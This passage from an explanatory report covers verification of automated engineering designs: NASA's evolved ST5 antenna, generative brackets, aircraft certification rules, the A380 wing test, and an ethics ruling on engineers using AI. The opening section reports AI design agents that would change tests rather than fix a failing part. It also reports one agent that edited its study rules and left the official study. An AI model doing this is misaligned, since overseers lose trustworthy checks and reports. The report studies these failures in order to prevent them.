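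If *p* is 10 percent and the oversights are independent, both miss the requirement 1 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5 percent, and with a correlation of 1 it is 10 percent, so the second check adds nothing. None of the four studies measured this correlation. Two copies of one model presumably share many oversights because they were trained on the same data. A model that leaves out sideways loads when designing a post may leave them out again when writing the load cases.

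A second copy of the model, used as a reviewer, can also introduce errors. In another of the stent team's experiments, on a single crown, a copy of the designing model reviewed the rules before the first simulation. In one session with Qwen 3.5, the reviewer objected to a correct volume formula. The designing agent accepted the objection, edited the rules and left the official study. The researchers told later agents not to edit the rules.

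A designer that also controls the test can respond to a failure by improving the part or changing the test, and changing the test usually takes less work. An agent instructed to reach a pass only has to find a reason to blame the test. Sometimes the test is at fault, as it probably was for the wiper and certainly was for the missing mass fields.

A strict separation therefore has drawbacks. If the agent had been unable to supply the mass fields, two sound structures would have kept failing the test. The stent researchers had to write a new geometric description and simulation by hand, and would have to do so again for each new part. One compromise is to let the designer report a suspected fault in the test but have someone else approve the change and rerun earlier designs under the new conditions. The licensed engineer who reviews a design can do this, provided they examine the loads and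 assumptions as well as the final stresses.

Separation alone doesn't supply a missing requirement: the stent's scoring program was independent of the agent, but it did not measure crimping force.

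## NASA's evolved antenna for the Space Technology 5 satellites

In 2006, NASA flew an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm on each of the three satellites of Space Technology 5 (ST5), a three-month mission to test new equipment for very small spacecraft. Each satellite weighed about 25 kilograms and was about half a meter across. The antenna was a bent wire, which engineers had built and measured on the ground before the flight. The redesigned stent, the optimized wings and the solar cavity, by contrast, existed only in simulation when their designers reported them.

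### The requirements

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the original requirements, which were for an orbit about 35,000 kilometers above the Earth.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmit and receive frequencies | 8,470 MHz and 7,209.125 MHz |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic at 40 to 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, all the way around |
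| Voltage standing wave ratio | Under 1.2 when transmitting, under 1.5 when receiving |
| Size | Fits in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |
| Mass | Under 165 g |

Gain compares the strength of the signal an antenna sends in one direction with that of an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It is measured here in dBic, a decibel scale for circularly polarized waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. At 0 dBic the two signals are equally strong, at 3 dBic the real antenna's is about twice as strong, and at −5 dBic it is about a third as strong. The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) indicates how much power the antenna reflects back into its cable. For a ratio *S*, the reflected share is ((*S* − 1)/(*S* + 1))², which is 0.8 percent when *S* is 1.2 and 4 percent when *S* is 1.5.

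NASA also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain toward the sides, rising to 4 dBic at 90 degrees from the axis. A contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, aimed for that pattern with a conventional design, a quadrifilar helix of four spiraling wires. The helix did not strictly meet the gain requirement in the table, but the mission managers accepted it. The written requirement therefore did not fully match what they wanted, and an optimizer that enforced it would have rejected an antenna they were willing to fly.

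### Two ways to describe a bent wire

Lohn and colleagues worked independently of the contractor. From experience with wire antennas, they chose a shape with four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The search designed one arm, and the program copied it to make the other three.

NASA used two evolutionary algorithms to design the antenna. One evolved short construction programs, with commands to add a wire of a given length and radius or to turn about one of three axes. These programs could branch to produce a forked arm. The other algorithm evolved a list of coordinates for the points where the wire bends, so an arm with four straight segments took 12 numbers and could not fork.

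The Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4, simulated every candidate by dividing its wires into short segments, calculating the current in each and adding up the radio waves the currents produced. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made it slow to simulate, so during the search the program replaced it with an infinite flat sheet of metal. The team then re-analyzed the good designs on a plate the shape and size of the satellite's top.

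### A score with a ceiling

The branching algorithm minimized this score:

*F* = VSWR term × gain term × outlier term

The VSWR term is the product of the adjusted ratios at the two frequencies. The program adds twice the excess to any ratio above 1.25 for receiving or 1.15 for transmitting, and counts any ratio below 1.1 as 1.1. The gain term is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic across about 800 directions. The outlier term is 1 plus 0.1 for every direction in which the gain is below about 0 dBic.

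Suppose an antenna has ratios of 1.4 for receiving and 1.2 for transmitting, both within the requirements, but a gain of −0.5 dBic in 20 directions. The adjusted ratios are 1.7 and 1.3, which multiply to 2.21. The gain and outlier terms are 3 each, so the score is 2.21 × 3 × 3, or about 20. An antenna with no faults gets the lowest and best possible score, 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1, or 1.21.

That limit probably helped to prevent gaming. When an optimizer maximizes a wing's lift-to-drag ratio, any error that overstates the ratio improves the score, but here a simulator error that predicted an absurdly high gain would not have improved the score any further. An error could still make a poor antenna look adequate. The half-decibel margin gave some protection, because the real antenna would still meet the requirement if the simulator overstated the power in a direction by 12 percent.

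The program also penalized antennas that worked only if they were built exactly as designed. It scored each antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. Thompson's tone detector had no such protection, because he scored it on a single chip. Lohn and colleagues noticed that antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, probably because a slight change in shape affects an antenna much as a slight change in frequency does.

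The coordinate-based algorithm used a cruder score, the sum of the squared shortfalls below 3 dBic at the two frequencies. This score left out VSWR, so an antenna could have scored perfectly while reflecting most of its power back into the cable.

Neither score measured how hard an antenna was to make. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm and found the branching one slightly difficult to manufacture without automated machines for bending and soldering wire. Random changes to the angles can represent a slightly misplaced bend, but not the difficulty of soldering a fork accurately.

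### A new orbit

Lohn and colleagues reported that the branching antenna, ST5-3-10, met every performance requirement when tested in a chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. But its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once the mismatch was corrected. This explanation is plausible, but the claim of full compliance rests partly on that prediction.

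During the antenna's flight-qualification tests, the mission changed launch vehicles and moved to a much lower orbit. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic at angles of 0 to 40 degrees from its axis. ST5-3-10 could not provide this because it sent no signal straight along the axis. Each arm had an identical arm opposite it, and the sideways currents in the two arms flowed in opposite directions, so their signals canceled along the axis. Currents parallel to the axis don't radiate along it either.

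Every antenna with four identical arms has this gap, so the algorithm could not have succeeded if the team had changed only the target gains. The team had built the four-arm rule into the description of the antenna, which had been a sensible way to shrink the search. They replaced the four arms with a single arm, and they ruled out branches because they had struggled to make branching antennas precisely enough.

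A single bent wire is lopsided, and each satellite spun about 40 times a minute, so a weak direction could have made the signal fade every 1.5 seconds. The team replaced the outlier term with one that penalized variation in gain around the axis. They also rewrote the gain term to target 2 dBic from 0 to 80 degrees and to triple the penalty for each decibel below 0. Shortfalls within 40 degrees of the axis counted about a tenth as much as those farther out. The target was therefore well above the new −5 dBic requirement, but meeting that requirement had low priority in the search.

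Changing the software and evolving the replacement, ST5-33-142-7, took less than a month. The first evolved antenna had taken about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. The first antenna would still have earned the same score under the original formula after the new orbit made it useless, so a person had to notice that the requirements had changed and that the old shape could never meet them.

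### Measurements and flight

Linden and colleagues report that the new antenna met the mission's requirements when tested in the Goddard chamber. They also measured pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite, which carries one antenna on top and one underneath.

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

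An antenna's efficiency is normally the share of the supplied power that it radiates as radio waves. The satellite's amplifier produced 1.5 watts, so if nothing else lost power, two helices would radiate about 0.6 watts and the mixed pair 1.2. However, it is hard to work out the efficiency of each type of antenna from the results for pairs. If the two antennas in the mixed pair shared the power equally and did not affect each other, their efficiency should have been about 66 percent, halfway between the results for the two matched pairs. The measured 80 percent suggests that the split was unequal, the antennas interacted or the measurement included something else.

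The evolved antenna also had an advantage in the comparison of coverage, because the helix still had the beam shape its designers had chosen for the abandoned orbit, as Carlisle and Webb explain in *Space Technology 5*. They name the fast, low-cost redesign as the evolved antenna's most significant advantage, ahead of its better coverage, higher efficiency and easier construction. The evolved antenna also needed no phasing circuit, so it had fewer parts.

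Neither score included vibration, heat or cold. The mission's ordinary test program covered these, and every component had to pass qualification before engineers installed it. They then tested the assembled satellites for random vibration, shock, performance in a vacuum at different temperatures, and electromagnetic interference. These tests would have revealed a wire that would snap during launch or interfere with another instrument, however good the antenna's gain was.

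The satellites launched on March 22, 2006, each with a helical antenna facing south and an evolved antenna facing north. They operated for their planned 90 days and communicated with ground stations in Antarctica, California, Spain and Australia. Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antennas were used extensively and performed very well. NASA's *Enabling Technologies* gives the result as "Operated well within specification". Linden and colleagues call the antenna the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

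The flight is strong evidence that the antenna worked, but weaker evidence that its gain matched the simulation. The satellites flew no higher than about 4,500 kilometers. With the same ground antenna, a signal from that height is about 60 times as strong as one from 35,000 kilometers, so a modest shortfall in gain might have gone unnoticed. The chamber tests are a better check on the simulator. Lohn and colleagues published measured gain curves for the first antenna, showing 2 to 4 decibels over a wide range of angles, but did not compare them point by point with the simulated values.

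### Why the antenna succeeded

The antenna's physics was unusually well suited to simulation. Engineers know the equations for currents in metal wires very well, and the simulator existed by 1981, more than 20 years before this project. Although the bent wire had an odd shape, the program was designed to analyze wires. By contrast, the four-legged robot's movement depended on how its feet slipped, which its simulator modeled badly.

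The most important requirements were also measurable. Chamber tests measured gain and VSWR, the same quantities the branching algorithm had optimized, so a design that exploited a flaw in the simulator would probably have failed. Each prototype was a small piece of wire, so it was practical to build several and learn from them. The mission also had a conventional antenna to fall back on if the evolved one failed.

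Dharna and colleagues argue that the same search behavior that finds exploits can speed up discovery when the objectives are well scoped, the checks are rigorous and scientists apply their judgment. The ST5 antenna fits that description, although one success can't show which condition mattered most.

The team repeated the approach on an antenna for TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite. The specification required two types of antenna element, one that only receives and one that both transmits and receives, and the search found a single design that met the requirements for both. Linden and colleagues report that laboratory results for the design corresponded well with the simulation. They expect similar success wherever simulators are fast, accurate and capable enough. Many of the problems engineers would most like to automate do not meet that condition. Two antennas from one team also provide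 little evidence about how the approach would work for cars or medical implants.

Later projects have applied design software to larger objects. Sandia Lab News reports that US national-laboratory researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, work that would normally take about two years. AI tools helped design the vehicles' internal structure. Sandia completed a drop test of a half-scale version in May. A successful test is good evidence about that vehicle, but to judge the simulator, engineers must compare its predictions with the measurements.

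### A bracket tested to failure

Ryan McClelland of Goddard made that comparison for a bracket on EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying planets around other stars. The bracket holds a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly. It had to survive the jolt of the parachute opening, stay out of the light path and weigh about 0.2 kilograms. Its lowest natural frequency, the slowest rate at which it vibrates freely, had to exceed 100 hertz so that the telescope's cooler would not shake it. Two engineers worked on the problem for two days. McClelland also gave it to commercial generative-design software based on topology optimization, which took about an hour. He calls the resulting parts "evolved structures", although the method is not an evolutionary algorithm.

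McClelland (2023), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, gives these calculated results:

| Design | Mass (kg) | Lowest frequency (Hz) | Peak stress (MPa) | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, version 1 | 0.59 | 137 | 26.3 | Machinable |
| Engineers, version 2 | 0.18 | 37 | 189 | Difficult |
| Engineers, version 3 | 0.27 | 65 | 103 | Difficult |
| Engineers, version 4 | 0.18 | 108 | 60.7 | Not practical |
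| Software, for machining | 0.20 | 147 | 14.8 | Machinable |
| Software, for 3D printing | 0.20 | 177 | 11.2 | Printable |

McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, claims more than a threefold improvement in frequency per kilogram. This figure compares the software's designs with version 3 and excludes version 4, which met the requirements but was hard for any shop to make. Compared with version 4, the improvement is 1.2 to 1.5 times. The software's real achievement was to produce light, stiff designs that a shop could make.

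McClelland had four versions of the software's designs made and tested. In the three vibration tests, the lowest frequency was within 3 percent of the prediction. The strength predictions were much less accurate. The brackets generally failed at more than three times the predicted load, which McClelland attributes to taking the highest stress at a single point in the FEA model. That error was on the safe side, but the simulation also ranked the designs wrongly. It predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the machined one, but the machined one was significantly stronger. An optimizer choosing between them for strength would therefore have picked a weaker bracket. McClelland suggests that the ranking was wrong because the data for the machined alloy were more accurate than the manufacturers' data for the printed ones.

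McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* turns such experience into rules for other engineers at Goddard. The software fills in bolt holes unless the user marks them as off limits. The user must also reserve space to insert each bolt and reach it with a tool, to avoid inaccessible screws like those in the shelf bracket. When a part holds a 10-kilogram component and a half-kilogram one, the software sometimes leaves the lighter component's mount disconnected, because that mount contributes so little to the score. The engineer can connect it by hand, or optimize the main structure first and add the mount in a second run.

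The guide also requires a detailed stress analysis before manufacture, because the coarse model used in the search misses local stress peaks. Interpreting that analysis still takes judgment. In one example, the calculated stress is 232.5 megapascals at a bolted surface and 83 megapascals one element away. The guide generally accepts the lower number, because the simulation holds the surface unrealistically rigid. The rule is reasonable, but "one element away" is farther from the bolt on a coarser mesh, so mesh size can affect whether a part passes.

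In NASA's *Generative Design*, McClelland warns that the algorithm sometimes makes structures too thin and that a person needs to review its results. He also says that human designs are no more robust than generated ones against unplanned loads. The bracket tests can't show whether he is right, because nobody built the engineers' versions. A fair test would apply the same unexpected sideways load to a machinable human design and a generated one of equal weight.

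## The aircraft rule on when analysis may replace a test

The EXCITE bracket was for a telescope carried by an uncrewed balloon. A manufacturer using a similar part in an airliner's structure must prove the part's strength to a regulator, and a calculation is often not enough. The US rule is section 25.307 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) standards for large airplanes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has almost the same text in CS-25, its specifications for large airplanes.

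The current US rule, as published in the eCFR, requires proof of strength for "each critical loading condition". It allows structural analysis alone only for the kind of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". In other cases, the manufacturer must run tests at loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), a guidance document, dates the rule's basic intent to the early 1940s, before engineers had FEA.

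### What the structure has to withstand

The limit load is the largest load the manufacturer expects in service. Multiplying it by a safety factor, normally 1.5, gives the ultimate load. Suppose a bracket's limit load is 10,000 newtons, about the weight of a small car. That load must not cause any harmful permanent bending. At the ultimate load of 15,000 newtons, the bracket may bend too much to be used again, but it must hold for at least three seconds without failing.

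The factor applies to the load, so a designer can't count it as an allowance for errors in the simulation. In the earlier example of a million equally strong brackets, the top-scoring bracket looked about 24 percent stronger than it was. If that bracket's simulated strength is exactly 15,000 newtons, its real strength is about 12,100. It would probably survive normal service, but it would not comply with the rule.

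A manufacturer may also skip the analysis and rely on testing alone. If the bracket is the only path for a flight load, the test load then has to be higher, because the tested bracket might be made of stronger metal than others. For metals, the FAA accepts an extra factor of 1.15, which raises the ultimate test load to 17,250 newtons. The increase does not apply if other members would take over the load when one fails. Those spare members add weight and do little until something breaks, so a search for the lightest structure may well remove them.

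The regulations list many of the loads, including maneuvers, gusts and landings, so an airliner's designer is less likely to forget one than the designer of the steel post was. They also require any analysis at ultimate load to account for how the structure deforms. The linear calculation for the post would not have met this requirement.

### Why an unfamiliar shape needs new tests

How much testing a structure needs depends largely on how closely it resembles one the manufacturer has already tested. The FAA and EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads*, which also covers section 25.307, both use the same three classes.

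| Class | Compared with structures already tested | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different geometry, load paths or materials | Analysis, plus new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Comparable design concepts and materials | Analysis backed by earlier tests, plus limited new ones |
| Derivative | Nearly identical concepts, stress levels and materials | Analysis backed by earlier tests |

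The manufacturer has to justify any class other than "new". Both agencies give the example of a change in wing rib spacing, which may call for additional tests because it can require extensive changes to the finite element model. Topology optimization usually changes far more than rib spacing.

The thin lattice described earlier would count as new for a manufacturer that had tested only L-shaped brackets. A converged mesh or a high confidence value from a surrogate would not change that, because neither checks the calculation against a real lattice. A separate rule in *14 C.F.R. Subpart D* requires tests to establish the suitability of every "questionable design detail and part".

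Once the manufacturer has built enough structures of one kind, such as lattice brackets, and tested them to failure, it can argue that the next one is "similar new". The argument is strongest when the software keeps producing related shapes, because a test of one arrangement of struts is weaker evidence about a part with a different arrangement.

Both agencies accept standard formulas without new tests where the load paths are well defined, and they concede that proving everything by test is usually impractical. For complex structures in modern aircraft, however, they consider FEA reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it.

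EASA applies the same reasoning to aerodynamic loads. It may accept CFD without new flight measurements if the airplane is similar in configuration and size to one the manufacturer has already developed, and if wind-tunnel results and earlier flight tests support the method. Winglets, a significantly different airfoil, a first use of significant sweep and a large change in size count as new features. An optimizer that adjusts 38 numbers describing a wing could easily introduce two or three of these features at once. If the calculated loads disagree with the measured ones, EASA wants the manufacturer to find the faulty part of the analysis instead of "applying blanket correction factors".

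### Material samples, joints and whole wings

Manufacturers usually arrange their tests as a pyramid, with many small tests at the base and very few at the top. At the base, they pull small samples called coupons until the samples break, to measure the material's strength. They then test details such as joints and access holes, followed by larger pieces such as a wing panel or a rib, and finally a complete wing or a nearly complete airframe. The higher tests reveal problems that the lower ones can't, such as a joint that carries more load than the analysis predicted because a neighboring part is stiffer than expected.

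The base of the pyramid is especially important for 3D-printed parts, and optimized shapes are often made by 3D printing. A printed part gets many of its properties during printing, whereas the properties of a rolled aluminum plate are known before anyone cuts it. EASA's *CS 25.601 General* recommends that manufacturers discuss printed parts with the agency early and plan a suitable pyramid of tests and analysis. For his Airbus-supported thesis, *Superior Structural Design Through Automated Topology Optimization and Advanced Manufacturing*, Muir (2018) tested printed titanium from a range of machines to get material data for his optimization templates.

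An optimized shape can also make the middle of the pyramid less useful. A conventional wing repeats the same few joints many times, so a test of one joint covers hundreds. In a branching structure, every junction may have a different shape and load, so the engineer has to decide which ones to test.

Other standards deal with how far to trust the simulation itself. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009) has projects assess factors such as verification, validation, the quality of the input data, uncertainty and the model's record of use. The decision-maker must receive this assessment with the results, along with a warning if the model was used outside its limits.

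The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a series of standards on verification and validation. Its V&V 20 standard, for fluid flow and heat transfer, subtracts the measured value from the simulated one and then estimates how much of the difference other uncertainties could explain:

combined uncertainty = √(numerical² + input² + measurement²)

The same arithmetic works for the shelf bracket. The program predicted 1.8 millimeters of sag and the bracket sagged 3 in the test, a difference of −1.2 millimeters. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.05 millimeters from the mesh, 0.2 from the thickness and stiffness of the steel, and 0.1 from the measurement. The combined uncertainty is 0.23, so the model's own error is roughly −1.0 to −1.4 millimeters. Thinner steel is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the engineer should look at the screws.

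Under V&V 40, the ASME standard for medical devices, a model needs more evidence if the decision depends heavily on it or if a wrong decision could seriously hurt someone. The FAA's guidance similarly has manufacturers consider how a structural failure would affect the airplane and its occupants when they decide how much to test.

### The A380 wing that broke at 1.45

The wing of the Airbus A380 failed its ultimate-load test in Toulouse on Tuesday, February 14, 2006, according to AviationPros' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). According to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006), the wings had already withstood the limit load. Both wings cracked between the engines at the same moment as the load approached 1.5 times that level, with the tips bent more than 24 feet (7.3 meters) above their normal position.

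FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture* reports that the wing failed at 1.45 times the limit load, though it gives the wrong month for the test. This load was 3.3 percent below the requirement. AIN points out that the finite element analysis had therefore predicted the failure to within about 3 percent, which is impressive for a structure of that size.

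The wing failed because it had no margin to absorb a 3 percent error. HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006) quotes Alain Garcia, then Airbus's executive vice president for engineering, as saying that the calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load" after a program to save weight. If strength predictions are right on average and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percent, a wing with no margin has a 50 percent chance of failing the test. A 5 percent margin reduces that chance to about 6 percent.

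In automated design, an optimizer that minimizes weight under a strength limit will normally remove material until it reaches that limit or another one. Its designs therefore tend to have no margin in the places that govern their strength, unless the engineer requires more strength than the regulation does.

Garcia first said that production aircraft would need essentially no modifications. Airbus then began installing a strengthening package on wings it had already built, as Kingsley-Jones reported in Flight International, while it worked on thicker or reshaped components for later wings. The package added strips on top of some stringers, the long stiffeners that run along the wing. A Flight International report, reproduced in the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*, gives the added weight as 30 kilograms, with 16 from the strips and 14 from the bolts.

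Airbus did not repeat the static test on a second wing. Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of its majority owner EADS, told Flight International that the test "will not be redone", and *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, a message on a safety researchers' mailing list, confirms that the manufacturer never had to repeat it. EASA's guidance permits this because the need for more testing after a failure below ultimate load depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure and whether the test can validate the analysis.

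There is a good case for that decision. Airbus had detailed measurements from a wing loaded until it broke, and the strengthened wing was nearly identical to the one tested, so few analyses could have had better support. But the test ended at the first failure, so it gave no direct evidence about whether another part of the wing would have broken between 1.45 and 1.5. For that range, Airbus had to rely on a corrected version of an analysis that the test had just shown to be slightly wrong.

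A wing can also hold the ultimate load for three seconds in a static test and still develop cracks over years of use. In 2019, EASA issued an inspection order after reports of cracks in the A380's outer rear wing spars, the beams that run along the wing. By 2024, later orders had extended the inspections to every A380 and to parts of the front spars, according to the engineering magazine Create.

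### Optimized parts on Airbus aircraft

Topology optimization had already helped shape another part of the A380 wing, the leading edge. BAE Systems used Altair's OptiStruct program to find a layout for the structure, then refined its dimensions with further optimization. Palmer reports in *Virtual engineering gives Airbus jumbo more lift* that this saved 500 kilograms and that workers assembled the structure into complete wings. The A380 began carrying passengers in 2007, so the optimized structure entered service. The weight saving is less certain, because Palmer quotes only Altair's managing director, and a short Flight Daily News item that gives the same figure quotes no one else.

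*Design of ribs in the leading edge of Airbus A380* (Kocvara, 2003) describes a related project that optimized the ribs under two load cases and led to a manufactured prototype. Kocvara claims weight savings of 15 to 20 percent over a traditional design. None of these accounts reports a strength test of the ribs. The rule still applied to the ribs, as it did to the rest of the wing. The strips that Airbus added in 2006 went on the stringers, not the leading edge.

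The "bionic partition" for the Airbus A320 is better known, but there is less evidence that airlines ever used it. It is a wall between the passenger cabin and the galley that also supports a folding seat for the crew. Autodesk, the software company that worked on it with Airbus, says it had to meet limits on weight, stress and displacement in a crash at 16 times the force of gravity (16g). The 2015 design was 45 percent lighter than the traditional part. Lau writes in *The Living and Autodesk Apply Bionic Design to an Airbus 320 Partition* that it was going through 16g crash tests for certification in early 2016.

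Industry EMEA later called that design a proof of concept and reported that the project had to give up 3D-printed metal, partly because of material requirements. A second version used a different manufacturing process. Such a change makes any earlier tests less useful, because the material and the details of the shape usually change with the process. None of the three accounts gives the results of the crash tests or reports that the partition entered airline service. Airbus had already estimated that the design approach could save nearly half a million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if it were used across the whole backlog of A320 orders.

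### Certification by analysis

Many manufacturers would like simulation to replace more physical tests, an approach called certification by analysis. Cost is the obvious reason, since a full-scale test can destroy a wing and take months to prepare. Software is also making the rest of the design process cheaper. Muir reports that automation cut the one-time cost of optimizing and designing small aircraft components by almost 75 percent. If a part cost $40,000 to design and $60,000 to test, that saving would raise testing's share of the total from 60 to 86 percent. Airliners contain thousands of small metal parts that might benefit from optimization, but few would be worth the cost of a separate test program.

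Simulation can also cover more conditions. A test to ultimate load often leaves the structure permanently bent, so the manufacturer can test only a few load conditions. A computer can apply thousands of them, each to an undamaged model. Flight tests also leave gaps, because testers can't produce a gust of a chosen strength and because, under EASA's guidance, measurements of flight loads generally need not go beyond about 80 percent of the limit load.

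The models are also improving. In *Finite Element Modelling of Very Large Composite Aircraft Wings*, a project by Imperial College London and Airbus, Pinho, Costa and colleagues show that engineers can run a very detailed model of a full wing up to complete failure. A model must be able to do this to replace the test, but it may still predict the wrong failure load or location.

The main objection is that a thousand simulated load conditions share the errors of one model. If the model represents a joint's behavior incorrectly, it probably does so in every condition. A physical test includes the real joint, whether or not anyone thought to model it. The objection is stronger for an optimized design, because the search has already used the model to select a shape that scores well on it. Running the same model again for the certification file therefore adds almost no evidence.

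Regulators have loosened the rule slightly. The FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards* proposed to match the European wording and allow a "sufficient" level of testing, which in some cases can stop short of ultimate load. Section 25.307 now includes that word, and the agency expected the change to lower costs without harming safety. The change seems sensible for structures that closely resemble tested ones. It helps the manufacturer of an unfamiliar optimized part less, because the case for skipping the test is weakest there, even though the savings would be largest.

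### AI as a design tool

The US text of section 25.307, as of June 2026, does not mention AI, and neither does the FAA's or EASA's guidance on it. The guidance also does not distinguish between structures designed by people and those designed by software. The agencies' best-known AI publications, the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance and EASA's concept paper on machine learning, both from 2024, are mainly about AI used aboard aircraft or in aviation operations, such as a camera system that recognizes a runway. Certifying such a system means showing that it will behave safely in flight. A bracket designed by AI contains no software, and an engineer can test it like any other bracket.

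This even treatment works well when AI only proposes the shape, because the analysis and tests that follow do not depend on where the shape came from. It is harder to apply when AI also does part of the analysis. EASA says in its guidance on flight loads that validating a method means validating "the complete package", including the input data. By that standard, a surrogate model that predicts wing loads is part of the method, and so is a language-model agent that decides where the loads act, as the agent in MechFoundry did. The manufacturer would have to show that the agent's choices are reliable for that kind of structure, even if the agent uses an FEA program that engineers have trusted for decades.

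## The engineer's duty to review: an American ethics ruling on AI

Aircraft regulators rely heavily on physical tests, but bridges and water plants are not tested to destruction to check their designs. For one-off works like these, the main safeguard is a professional engineer, licensed and subject to discipline by an American state, who reviews the design and puts a personal seal on the drawings. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary association, has a Board of Ethical Review that publishes opinions on how its code of ethics applies to particular situations. Case 24-2 concerns an engineer who used AI to draft a report and a set of plans.

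The case number refers to 2024, but FL PE Matters (2025) listed the opinion among five new ones in September 2025. It was the only one about AI. Such opinions are not law. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* states that they "do not constitute legal advice", and state boards hold the power to suspend or revoke a license.

### A careful review and a cursory one

In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Engineer A is a licensed environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence as a writer. Client W wanted a report on a newly recognized groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site that Engineer A had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had recently retired.

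Engineer A gave the client's information to an open-source AI program, which drafted the report. Engineer A then checked the report's key facts against journal articles, searched the web for copied phrases and reworded some passages. For the plans, Engineer A used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool, gave the results only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site.

Client W was satisfied with the report, apart from minor edits, but said it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. The opinion doesn't mention any score that the drafting tool was optimizing, so this isn't clearly specification gaming. But the missing safety features resemble the shelf bracket's inaccessible screws, because the software left out a requirement and the user didn't notice.

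### The board's three answers

The board first considered whether Engineer A's use of AI for the report was ethical and concluded that it partly was. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, much as one would review an intern's draft, so the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control. But Engineer A had not asked permission to share the client's private information and had left out citations to technical sources.

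The privacy finding depends on where the software ran. The board says uploading the information to an open-source AI interface amounted to making it public. That may be true of a website, but an open-source program can also run on the engineer's own computer without sending the data anywhere.

The second question was whether Engineer A could ethically use AI for the plans and give them only a high-level review. The board found nothing wrong with using the tool, but it ruled that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing the plans without maintaining responsible charge, the direct control and personal knowledge that licensing law requires. It said AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work". An engineer should set the guidelines and constraints beforehand, challenge the software's output and understand it before accepting it.

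The board compared this case with an earlier one, 98-3, in which an engineer bought a CD-ROM marketed as making any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, then offered design services without experience in the field. Unlike that engineer, Engineer A was competent to do the work, but still failed to meet the duty by relying on the plans without proper oversight.

On the third question, the board said Engineer A did not have to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. However, in its discussion the board said that the AI had fundamentally shaped both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit, while in its conclusion it only advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. Disclosure would be useful for optimized designs, because a client who knows that software chose the shape can ask which loads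 and limits the software was given.

The ruling on the plans is convincing, but the case was easy because the client found obvious errors, which the board treated as evidence of a poor review. The opinion gives little help with a design whose fault would not show in an ordinary reading of the drawings.

### What a seal attests

Under North Carolina's rule 21 NCAC 56.0701(d), an engineer may seal a document only after being in responsible charge of the work. An engineer who seals a document therefore attests to having controlled the work and accepts responsibility for it, but does not guarantee that the design is free of errors.

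Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation from the state's licensing board, goes through the rule point by point. The engineer must:

- directly control and supervise the work, and have full professional knowledge of it
- review the work while it is in progress as well as at the end, with authority to change or reject it
- know the project's scope, needs, limits and special requirements
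- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions
- keep the calculations, drawings and other records, and accept full responsibility

The engineer bears the burden of proving responsible charge. NSPE's definition also requires involvement from conception to completion, so reviewing finished drawings without taking part in their development is not enough. An engineer who chooses the loads, materials and limits for an optimizer is involved from the start, but one who seals a finished shape from somebody else's optimizer probably doesn't meet the definition, even if they check it carefully.

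The same board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) also require an engineer who uses AI to be capable of "reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

Other American guidance is less specific. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) concludes that existing rules already cover AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers states its position in *Policy Statement 573* (2024). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, adopted a statement in 2025. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shares that statement with the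 state's engineers and notes that Idaho has not made it law.

| Source | What the engineer should do with AI output |
|---|---|
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Review it for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted principles |
| ASCE | Keep responsibility for the project and not let AI replace professional judgment |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Verify the input data, understand the results and be able to reproduce them without AI |
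| NCEES statement, circulated in Idaho | Check it independently before use, and document the methods, data and assumptions |

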